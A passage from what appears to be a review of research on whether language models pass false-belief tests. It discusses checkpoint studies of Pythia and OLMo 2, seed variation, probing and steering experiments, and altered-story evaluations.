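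The tree helped because family membership measures relatedness only crudely. A regression with family intercepts treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, since all three are Indo-European. It likewise treats the base version of OLMo 2 13B as equally close to its own tuned version and to OLMo 2 7B, which came from a separate training run.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, showed that researchers can build such trees for language models without knowing how developers trained them. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the same unfinished texts and measured how often each pair continued them with the same few characters. They then used methods from genetics to turn these similarities into trees, which mostly recovered the known families. The trees also mixed Pythia with Meta's OPT and some Falcon models, which were trained on versions of the same collection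 of web pages. OpenAI's ada, babbage and curie were close to this group, while text-davinci-002 was closer to other Falcon models. Models that one company sells as a series may therefore not form a single family.

Yax and colleagues also predicted about half of the variation in benchmark scores from these similarities. They tested each prediction on a family they had left out completely, because scores within a family can be highly correlated. The method predicted differences between families about as well as differences within them.

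A tree of this kind could replace the simple family labels in a reanalysis of the false belief surveys. The genetic methods need some adaptation because they assume that common ancestors are extinct, whereas the base model behind a tuned model is often in the same sample. Controlling for the tree also risks removing some of the effect of size that researchers want to measure. If larger models continue texts in similar ways because they are large, a tree built from those continuations will partly reflect size.

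A slope within families still mixes the effect of parameter count with other differences between the models. A developer may train larger models on more text, distil only the smaller ones, or stop adjusting the training settings sooner for the models that take the most compute to run. Family intercepts don't remove these differences because they only account for what all members of a family share.

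## Following models through training

Surveys of finished models compare models that differ in many ways. Checkpoints from one training run allow a narrower comparison, because the amount of text grows while the parameter count, architecture and developer stay the same. Researchers can also use checkpoints to compare models of different sizes at the same number of training tokens. This is useful for OLMo 2, because the 13B version trained on about 5 trillion tokens in its main stage and the 7B version trained on about 3.9 trillion.

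A checkpoint is not quite equivalent to a model trained on less text, however. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of training, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had that final stage. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on 40 billion tokens from start to finish with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. On tests of completing or choosing a text, the finished model led by 0.3 percentage points. After both had the same further training on mathematics, the finished model solved 18% of a set of easy problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9%. The 192 passages resemble the completion tests more than the mathematics problems, so the distortion is probably small for them, but part of any improvement late in training could come from the way a run ends.

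### Pythia and OLMo 2

Rivière and colleagues gave the passages to checkpoints of seven base models. Four were Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 299 billion tokens. The other three were the 1B, 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2.

The Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, whatever their size. So did OLMo 2 1B, although it trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in the main stage of training. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text.

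The first two columns of percentages below are accuracies they report for six of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the first two using the equations for accuracy and response bias.

| | Training tokens | False Belief | True Belief | Overall accuracy | Share of Start answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 299 billion | 49.1% | 52.7% | 51% | 48% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 299 billion | 39.5% | 58.5% | 49% | 41% |
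| Pythia 12B | 299 billion | 34.3% | 64.1% | 49% | 35% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 46.8% | 53.1% | 50% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 45.1% | 61.2% | 53% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 48.5% | 64.2% | 56% | 42% |

These are averages over all the checkpoints tested, and they mostly reflect early training because Rivière and colleagues spaced the checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale. If ten checkpoints were spaced this way from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, seven would fall within the first 300 billion. The averages therefore understate what the two larger OLMo 2 models could do by the end of training. On False Belief passages with "goes to get", for example, the 13B model averaged 29.5% over training but finished slightly above 50%.

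Pythia 12B is as accurate as OLMo 2 13B on the True Belief passages, but its False Belief accuracy is so low that its overall accuracy is 49%. The larger Pythia models chose End more often, regardless of what the character had seen. Size therefore changed the Pythia models' response bias but left their sensitivity at about zero.

The late changes in OLMo 2 13B also involved bias. Near the end of the main stage, its accuracy suddenly dropped on True Belief passages with "thinks" and rose on False Belief passages with "goes to get". Both are shifts towards Start. Sensitivity must also have grown, because a shift in bias alone cannot lift overall accuracy above 50% on a balanced set.

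### The interaction between size and text

Rivière and colleagues tested their conclusion with a regression on individual answers. Leaving out the terms for the knowledge state and the cue, it has the form

log odds of a correct answer = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × tokens + b₃ × size × tokens

Size and tokens are both measured in standard deviations from their means. The effect of one more standard deviation of size is b₁ + b₃ × tokens, so a positive b₃ means size helps more in models that have trained on more text. The estimate of b₃ was 0.07, with a standard error of 0.008.

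The 0.07 is probably a change in log odds, although the paper calls the regression linear, which would normally make it a change in the proportion of correct answers. The same regression gives 1.31 for the interaction between knowledge state and cue, and the paper's average accuracies imply about 1.2 for that interaction in log odds but only about 0.3 in proportions. Near 50% accuracy, 0.07 log odds is a little under 2 percentage points. The accuracy gain associated with an extra standard deviation of size is therefore about 2 points larger with one standard deviation more text than average than with an average amount. The effect is small partly because most of the checkpoints were at chance.

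The estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. Pythia's training ended at 299 billion tokens, so nearly all the variation in the amount of training text comes from the three OLMo 2 runs. The coefficient mainly reflects the fact that two of those runs improved and the smallest did not. Each run contributes thousands of answers, but they all concern the same 192 passages, tested at successive checkpoints. The regression gives each model its own baseline but not its own rate of improvement, so it attributes any difference in how fast the three runs improved to size, even if some of it was due to chance.

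### Does the evidence show that both are needed?

The evidence for the two halves of the claim differs in quality. A good comparison supports one half, that text without size is not enough. OLMo 2 1B and 7B come from the same developer and trained on almost the same number of tokens, yet only the 7B model improved. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes one reason why a small model might stop benefiting from text. In Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters, accuracy on standard tests fell late in training. Earlier work attributes this "saturation" to a mismatch between a small model's short internal vectors and the large vocabulary it has to predict. It is uncertain whether this also limits a model with a billion parameters.

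Comparing Pythia 12B with OLMo 2 13B, which is nearly the same size, does not by itself show that a large model also needs a large amount of training text, because the two also differ in the kind of text they used and in how their developers trained them. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a curated collection of English documents, while OLMo 2 was trained on a newer mixture of web pages, code, academic papers and other sources. If OLMo 2's text contained more stories about people's mistaken beliefs, for instance, its models could do better even if the total amount of text made no difference.

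The early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B are better evidence. They have the same parameter count as the later ones and come from the same training run, but they score at chance. This shows, without relying on Pythia, that 13 billion parameters are not enough by themselves. The amount of training text required could still depend on its quality.

Comparing the two families at equal token counts would help to separate these explanations. If OLMo 2 7B and 13B were still at chance after 299 billion tokens, when Pythia's training ended, Pythia might only have needed more text. If they were already well above chance, differences in the text or the training method would have to be part of the explanation. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens before its scores settled above chance, so the amount of text is a plausible explanation of Pythia's failure.

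Qi and colleagues' experiments on mathematics are an example of a controlled test of the interaction. They trained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same text, completed every training schedule, and then gave all the models the same further training. The scores below are for mathematics problems, using the most common of 16 answers as the model's answer to each.

| General training text | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
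|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| 160 billion tokens | 14.2% | 26.4% |

Doubling the training text had no effect on the smaller model's score but doubled the larger model's. Rivière and colleagues propose the same pattern for false belief, but these two models don't differ in data and method as Pythia and OLMo 2 do. The pattern did not extend to every task. On a group of other reasoning tests, the two models scored 25.6% and 26.0% at 160 billion tokens. An interaction between model size and amount of training text in mathematics therefore makes one in false belief more plausible but can't establish it.

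### The floor in Pythia

Pythia offers the best available control over training data for studying the effect of size. Its developers trained ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same documents in the same order for the same number of steps. A difference between two of them therefore can't come from the amount or quality of the text, as it could in a comparison across model families.

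On the 192 passages, however, every model scores about 50%, which could mean that size has no effect or that its effect would appear only after more training. Statisticians call this a floor effect. If the Pythia models in the 41-model survey by Trott and colleagues also scored near 50% at every size, the slope within that family was close to zero, and the survey's gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in size must come from the other families or from differences between families.

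Whether a model scores above chance can depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, somewhat fewer than Pythia's models saw. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when they had to pick the letter of the right answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They averaged 37.5% when they were scored on whether they gave the text of the right answer the highest probability. The models had learned some of the material but could not yet answer by letter. A 13-billion-parameter model from the same laboratory improved suddenly on the letter version at around 800 billion tokens.

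The false belief passages already use the easier kind of format, since the model only has to complete a sentence. But scoring each answer as right or wrong can still hide a weak sensitivity that log odds might reveal. Madaan and colleagues compared right-or-wrong scores with the underlying probabilities on COPA, a 100-question test of cause and effect. The rank correlation with training progress was 0.56 for right-or-wrong scores and 0.90 for probabilities. Comparing log odds between the two knowledge states at each Pythia size would be a fairer test of whether floor-level scores reflect a real lack of sensitivity.

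### Grammar first, false belief later

Kouwenhoven and colleagues followed all four sizes of OLMo 2 through training. They used 50 evenly spaced checkpoints for each size, and every available checkpoint for the 7B model. They also tested the 7B model on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

OLMo 2 7B exceeded 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens and stayed there. Its false belief scores took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance, about 12 times as long, and they went on fluctuating. (The main text of the paper puts the two milestones at 0.05% and 12.5% of training and calls this a 25-fold difference. Those percentages differ by a factor of 250 and don't match the token counts, which come from the more detailed appendix.)

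The order is clear, but the ratio means little because the two milestones are so different. One is a high score on 6,700 sentence pairs, and the other is staying above chance by any margin on 192 passages. If the passages were independent, a model would need to score about 57% at a single checkpoint to be distinguishable from chance, which is also what OLMo 2 7B scored at the end. The model could therefore have been slightly sensitive well before 300 billion tokens. This may also be why Rivière and colleagues place the improvement later in training, when it had become large enough to detect.

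Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked the two knowledge states separately with a stricter score, which counted an answer as correct only if the model was right with both "thinks" and "goes to get". On this score, True Belief and False Belief accuracy diverged during training at every model size. In the 7B model, False Belief accuracy fell as training went on, even though overall accuracy rose.

The fluctuations make any single checkpoint unreliable. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found considerable variation from one checkpoint of the 7B model to the next, although the general trend was the same in the full set as in the sample of 50. Averaging the last several checkpoints would give a steadier estimate of the final score. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread of scores across those last checkpoints to estimate a benchmark's noise with little compute.

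### What tuning adds at a fixed size

After OLMo 2's main training, the Allen Institute for AI trains it briefly on specialised text and then tunes it in three stages: on example answers (supervised tuning), on preferences between answers (preference tuning) and on answers that a program can check. The institute publishes a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers can see what each one adds while the parameter count stays the same.

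In both studies, most of the gain on False Belief passages came with supervised and preference tuning. The 13B model improved markedly on False Belief passages that end with "goes to get", and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that tuning had little effect on its True Belief accuracy. A mere shift towards Start could have produced the improvement, but it would also have lowered True Belief accuracy. Tuning therefore seems to have made the model's answers more sensitive to what the character saw.

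Instruction tuning affected the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, differently. Its True Belief accuracy dropped considerably on passages with "goes to get", while its False Belief accuracy rose somewhat, which looks more like a change of bias. The 32B model lost True Belief accuracy too. A single coefficient for instruction tuning, like the one in the 41-model survey, averages over these opposite effects.

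The stages always come in the same order, so the results show what preference tuning adds after supervised tuning, but not what it would do alone. The effect of "thinks" appeared in the 13B model late in its main training and persisted through all the tuning that followed.

### One run for each size

Each OLMo 2 curve comes from a single training run. A number called the seed determines the random initial values of the parameters and the shuffled order of the documents, so another seed would produce a different model of the same size. Trott and colleagues list random seeds among the reasons findings about one model may not generalise to others.

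Van der Wal and colleagues studied this by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy on standard tests was mostly stable, and larger models reliably beat smaller ones except on tests where all of them scored at chance. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in prediction error and lower final scores. Anyone who had trained only one of those two would have underestimated what a model of that size could do.

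Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with two equally common answers, two models with a κ of 0.5 give the same answer 75% of the time, so they would disagree on 48 of the 192 passages.

These models are too small to tell us much about false belief, since even Pythia 12B was at chance. The evidence on how much larger models vary between training runs is mixed. Among Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models, all trained on documents in the same order, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.1 points on a large test to about 2 points on COPA. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points on an average of several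 tests and by 1.6 points on BLiMP. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much greater variation in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initial parameters changed.

If false belief accuracy varies between runs as much as COPA scores do, two models of the same size would differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in 20. OLMo 2's overall accuracy rises by 5.7 points from 1B to 7B, by 6.8 from 7B to 13B and by 8.8 from 13B to 32B. Variation between runs would then be an unlikely explanation for the two later increases, while the first only just exceeds 5.5 points. The order of the four models is also some evidence, because if size made no difference, accuracy would rise at every step only one time in 24.

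That calculation assumes the scores of different runs cluster around one average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that for some skills the scores form two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. They trained small models with 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but a series with one run per size could show a sudden jump.

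An invented example shows how such a series can mislead. Suppose the chance that a run learns the false belief task is 20% at 1 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 80% at 13 billion. With one run at each size, the chance that only the 1B model fails is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%. The chance that only the 13B model succeeds is also 32%. Researchers would be equally likely to place a threshold between 1B and 7B or between 7B and 13B, although there is no threshold. In one series out of five, a smaller model would succeed where a larger one failed.

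Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in larger models. They reset the last layers of Qwen 2.5 to random values and trained them again, 80 times for each mixture of text. With one mixture, the runs at 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups, one of which never learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. At 1.5 billion, all the runs learned the format.

Their experiment on grammar may be the closest parallel to OLMo 2. The training sentences fitted two different rules for forming a question, so only unfamiliar sentences could reveal which rule a model had learned. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, but some consistently applied the wrong one. Similarly, many stories in which a character leaves the room fit both a rule about what people saw and a cruder rule that absent people are mistaken. OLMo 2 7B leans towards End and the 13B version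 towards Start, but one run of each is not enough to tell whether the difference comes from their sizes or their seeds.

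## Experiments inside models

All the evidence so far comes from models' answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity while it processes a story, or change that activity and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments can identify causes that comparing scores can't, though most study one model at a time.

### Probing and intervention

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about the story from one of these vectors:

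probability that a statement is true = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w and b are weights that researchers fit to example stories, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If a probe predicts well on new stories, the vector contains information about that fact, but the model may not use that information when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the vector and letting the model finish.

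Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The probes had to predict whether a statement such as "the jug contains almond milk" was true in fact, and whether it was true from Noor's point of view. Probes on many heads could predict the facts. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

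The probes could read Noor's belief from the activity of the best heads, but pushing that activity in the direction that stood for "true for Noor" had almost no effect on the answers. False Belief accuracy went from 33% to 30%. Pushing it in the direction that stood for "true for Noor but false in fact" had a large effect, while random directions had very little. The table shows the large effect in Mistral and in a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The last column is calculated from the others.

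| | True Belief | False Belief | Both versions right | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% | 3% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% | 7% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% | 1% |

Both models became more inclined to answer that Noor believes the jug still holds oat milk, which is a change in response bias. Sensitivity also rose. The difference between the knowledge states (here, the fourth column minus the fifth) went from 28 to 51 points in Mistral and from 20 to 37 in DeepSeek. But DeepSeek got hardly any more stories right in both versions, and its gain came from stories it had previously got wrong in both.

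### Belief probes and model size

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, used the same kind of story to probe 12 models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Size made little difference to the probes' accuracy on the facts, which was 95% even for the smallest model. Accuracy on the character's belief rose with size, reaching about 60% in Pythia 12B and 80% in Llama 2 13B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap between these two similar-sized models to Llama 2's training text, which was nearly seven times as long. Further training also helped, as probes on the chat version of Llama 2 7B did better than probes on the base version of Llama 2 13B.

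Among the three base Llama 2 models, accuracy closely followed the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.98), but a line through only three points nearly always fits well. The five base Pythia models (R² = 0.96) are better evidence because they were all trained on the same text.

Larger models, however, also give a probe some advantages unrelated to belief. Their vectors are longer, with 5,120 numbers in Pythia 12B and 512 in the smallest model, so the probe has more weights to fit. They also have more layers to choose from, and the analysis of size used each model's best layer. Bortoletto and colleagues addressed the first problem by compressing the vectors, and recovered most of the accuracy with less than a tenth of the dimensions. A stricter comparison would give every model's probe the same number of dimensions and the same choice of layers. In the final version of the study, *Brittle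 Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) added control tasks and again concluded that both size and further training improve the representation of others' beliefs.

Larger Pythia models had better representations, as read by a probe, but did not give better answers. The base models with 1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters all got 44% of the True Belief questions right and 44% of the False Belief ones, and these were the same stories. We would see this if the models always picked the answer in the same position.

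### Looking back to what a character saw

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses information in a story to answer a question about a character's belief. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The story also specifies whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" if he could see her and "unknown" if he couldn't.

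The researchers mainly used interchange interventions. They ran a model on two stories, copied the vector at a chosen token and layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the answer changed as they had predicted from a hypothesis about what the vector contained, the hypothesis was probably correct.

The most striking result came from copying the vector at the last token before the answer from one story into another. The right answer was "tea" in the original story, where it was the first drink mentioned, and "coffee" in the new story, where it was the second. When Prakash and colleagues copied the vector between layers 34 and 52 of Llama 3 70B, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink mentioned in the new one. The vector must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" and not yet the word "tea". Copying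 it after layer 56 did produce "tea".

Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback. The model attaches a label to information in the story and places a copy of the label at a later token. When the information is needed, the model's attention heads match the two copies and retrieve what is stored beside the first.

The sentence about what Bob can see starts a separate lookback. The researchers took vectors from a story in which he could see and copied them into one in which he couldn't, which should change the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

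- Copying only the sentence about visibility worked between layers 10 and 23.
- Copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31.
- From layer 24 to layer 31, neither change worked alone, but making both together did.

This fits the lookback account, since changing only one half of a ticket means the two halves no longer match. What the model fetches is less certain. Prakash and colleagues think it is a label for the observed character, here Carla, which the model then uses to find her drink.

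They found the same steps in Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B, with no obvious difference in method despite a 29-fold difference in size. But they chose models that scored above 80% and used only stories that the models got right, so their results can't show which step goes wrong in a smaller model that fails.

### The value slot and the router

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked how a model keeps what a character believes apart from what is true. In their first test, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees only one of them do it, and the model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The right answer is the colour used by the painter she saw. The order of the painters varied at random, so always naming the last colour would score about 50%.

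Three 7B models (from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo families) solved the task in either order, and the next experiments looked for the parts of the models that produce such answers. Prakash and colleagues had mostly copied whole vectors. Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the vector that was enough to change the answer:

new vector = original + P (donor − original)

The donor is the vector from another text. P keeps only a few directions, typically eight out of several thousand. A search adjusts P until copying those directions changes the answer as intended. The researchers then test the resulting P on new items.

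Steele and colleagues first compared beliefs of Anna's that the text states with beliefs that the model has to work out from what she saw. Directions that the search found for one kind also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of their original effect in the base models. They call this shared part of the vector the value slot because it holds the colour that the model attributes to Anna.

Next they changed the text instead of the model's activity. When they switched which painter the character saw, the answer changed in 99% of cases in Qwen 2.5 7B and 99.5% in Mistral 7B. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what the character saw changed none of Qwen's answers and 5% of Mistral's. On this simple task, the models' answers depend almost completely on what the character saw when the text doesn't state the belief.

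The main experiment gave the cup two colours, the one Anna believed it had and its real one. The value slot did not distinguish between them, so it was not what chose which colour to answer with. Directions found by changing answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their original effect. Yet a probe on the colour words in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct identified perfectly, in nearly every layer, whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality.

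Steele and colleagues found the choice between belief and reality at the end of the question, in a set of directions they call the router. To test it, they copied the router part of the vector from a text about Anna's belief concerning a different object in a different colour. The answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, in all 90 test items for each of three models. If the router part carried a colour, the answer should have become the other object's colour. A separate set of directions switched answers from belief to reality. Using either set to make the other's switch had at most 28% of the effect.

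Copying shows that a change can produce an answer, but the model may not normally produce it that way. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the router directions without copying anything in. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model normally relies on the router directions for this kind of text.

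These experiments have some limits. The texts come from a small set of templates, and both Qwen 7B versions passed the preliminary accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of items, while the 14B model passed on all five. Copying the belief router into a question that already asked about belief disrupted some of Qwen's answers, although copying a pure switch should have changed nothing. Because the texts state the belief, the router experiments test only how a model selects a belief, while the painter task also tests how it works one out.

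### The boundary between 3B and 7B

Steele and colleagues tested three 3B models (Qwen 2.5, Pythia and Falcon3) on the painter task, and all three failed by the study's standard. They conclude that the ability emerges sharply between 3B and 7B and that the boundary "tracks scale rather than one family's quirk".

However, only Qwen appears among both the failures at 3B and the successes at 7B. The other four results, failures by Pythia and Falcon3 and successes by Mistral and OLMo, can't separate size from family. Pythia's 6.9B and 12B models stayed at chance on the 192 passages, so they may well fail the painter task too. Both Pythia and Falcon3 have versions at about 7B, and testing them would take little effort.

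Even in Qwen, the change is less sharp than "failure" suggests. The 3B model got 87% right. Its accuracy was 28 points higher when the seen painter acted last, which implies nearly 100% in that order and a little over 70% when the unseen painter acted last. A model that only repeated the last colour would have scored 0% in the latter case. Qwen 3B was therefore sensitive to what Carol saw, but biased towards the last colour. It failed because Steele and colleagues required equal performance in both orders.

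When the prompt included four worked examples, the 3B model reached 87% without depending on the order. Steele and colleagues accept that the boundary on this task partly reflects whether the prompt brings out an ability the model already has. Worked examples did less to close the gap on texts with both a believed and a real colour. They raised the 7B model to 95%, but the 3B model's answers came to depend on the order of the clauses. This is better evidence that the smaller model lacks something, though it comes from one pair of models.

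The boundary also depends on the task. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on their stories about Bob and Carla, and this table shows ten of those models.

| | Bob and Carla can't see each other | The text says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 95% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 72% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B, tuned | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 87% | 43% |
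| Qwen 2.5 14B, tuned | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 32B, tuned | 81% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, tuned | 88% | 97% |

Qwen 2.5 7B solves the painter task but gets 6% here. Much of this low score must come from the format, since the model has to follow a list of instructions and sometimes answer "unknown", which base models do badly. Among tuned models, Qwen 14B beats models about twice its size from two other families. Within each family, though, the larger model always does better on the second task when both had the same kind of training. These results support an advantage for size within families, but not a particular size threshold.

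In a harder version of the colour task, the question was what Anna thinks Ben thinks. When Ben was mistaken, instruction tuning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 9% to 94% with no change in model size. But the base model also reached nearly 100% when the prompt led it through the two steps.

### The "think" vector

The router selects between a character's belief and reality. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for a cruder mechanism, an internal source of the shift towards Start that "thinks" produces in the 192 passages. They used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, whose answers differ greatly between the two endings.

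The 192 passages form 96 pairs that differ only in the ending. For each pair, the researchers took the vector at the last token of the version with "thinks" and subtracted the vector from the version with "goes to get". The differences give a "think" vector v, which they added to the model's activity in new runs:

new activity = old activity + λv

Setting λ = 1 should make an ending with "goes to get" act more like one with "thinks", and setting λ = −1 should do the reverse.

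A vector built from all 12 scenarios might contain clues about particular stories, such as the words for their locations. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore left out one scenario at a time. To steer the model on Sean's book, for example, they would use a vector built from the 88 pairs in the other 11 scenarios. This guards against clues from a single story but doesn't remove differences that recur in every scenario, such as "in the" versus "from the" just before the location.

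They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the clearest effects in layers 10 to 12.

| | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False Belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| False Belief, "thinks" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| True Belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| True Belief, "thinks" | Little effect | Accuracy rises |

In terms of locations, subtracting the vector moves answers towards End in all four conditions. Adding it moves answers towards Start after "goes to get", whether or not the character saw the move. The vector therefore mainly controls response bias. The one exception is that False Belief accuracy fell when the researchers added the vector to passages that already had "thinks". Accuracy there had been close to its maximum, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the redundant addition disrupted the model.

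In their abstract, they call the vector "the causal driver" of the model's behaviour on the test, which slightly overstates the result. The experiment shows that changing the activity in this direction changes the answers. They could test whether the ordinary effect of "thinks" depends on this direction by removing only that direction and checking whether the gap between the two endings disappears, much as Steele and colleagues did with the router. They also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

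### Why an intervention doesn't explain the effect of size

An intervention changes a model's activity while keeping its parameters fixed. This removes the confounds in comparisons between model families, but it also means that an intervention can't show what more parameters would do. The router helps explain why OLMo 2 7B gives one answer rather than another, but not why a 7B model might do better than a 3B one.

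That would require finding a step that works in the larger model, showing that it is weak or missing in the smaller one, and supplying it to see whether the smaller model improves. Steele and colleagues looked for the router only in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether Qwen 3B has one.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered models of several sizes by adding a vector to their internal activity. The vector was the average difference between a model's activity for right and wrong answers. In the base version of Llama 2 13B, it raised True Belief accuracy from 52% to 85% and False Belief accuracy from 44% to 88%. The unsteered 70B model scored 90% and 87%. The smaller model nearly matched one about five times its size without any new parameters, which suggests that it already contained much of the necessary information but didn't use it. But the vector came from answers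 to the same type of question, so it may have corrected a problem with the answer format that the 70B model didn't have.

Qwen 2.5 would be a good model family to study next, since its 3B and 7B versions behave differently on texts that include both a believed and a real colour. If the 3B model had a working value slot but no router, that would identify the router as what it lacks. Repeating the search in other families could then show whether their small models lack it too.

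## Whether the thing that grows is sensitivity to knowledge

The 192 passages are balanced, so larger models must be scoring higher by responding to some difference between the True Belief and False Belief versions. But the versions differ in wording as well as in what Sean knows, so the models may be responding mostly to the wording.

Larger models may just have learned how such stories usually go. When someone in a story moves an object while its owner is away, the owner usually looks in the wrong place, and when the owner sees the move, the owner looks in the right one. A model that had learned both patterns could get all 192 passages right without working out what Sean knows. Counterbalancing rules out only the cruder strategy of treating every character as mistaken, which would score 50%.

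Larger models may also just be better at language, and so follow all kinds of stories more accurately. Their sensitivity to what Sean knows would then be real, but only a small part of a general improvement.

### Altered stories

A model that relies on a familiar plot should fail when a small change makes the usual ending wrong. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this on GPT-3.5, then the best performer on Kosinski's tasks, with four changes to each of two stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the usual answer (chocolate or the first container), which was wrong after each change.

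| Change to the story | After "believes" or "thinks" | After "loves eating" or "will look for" |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
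| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

When the ending used a verb of belief, GPT-3.5 gave the usual answer every time. The other ending lowered the probability of that answer in all eight stories, which resembles the effect of "thinks" in the 192 passages. The results were also sensitive to formatting. Ullman first reported that the model failed both versions of the transparent bag story, then traced one of the failures to an accidental double space in the prompt.

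Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine knows that 5 × 5 is 25 but can't multiply 213 by 261, we conclude that it has memorised some answers and hasn't learned to multiply. This is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general ability to reason about beliefs. It is less useful for deciding whether sensitivity increases with size, because every imperfect model fails by this standard.

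In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's changes into a set of 183 questions about 40 stories, and added stories in which the label is correct. They tested 15 models and concluded that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb. On the stories with a transparent container and a misleading label, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 18.8% right. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on Kosinski's original tasks, so its advantage disappeared when the familiar ending no longer applied, as the plot explanation predicts.

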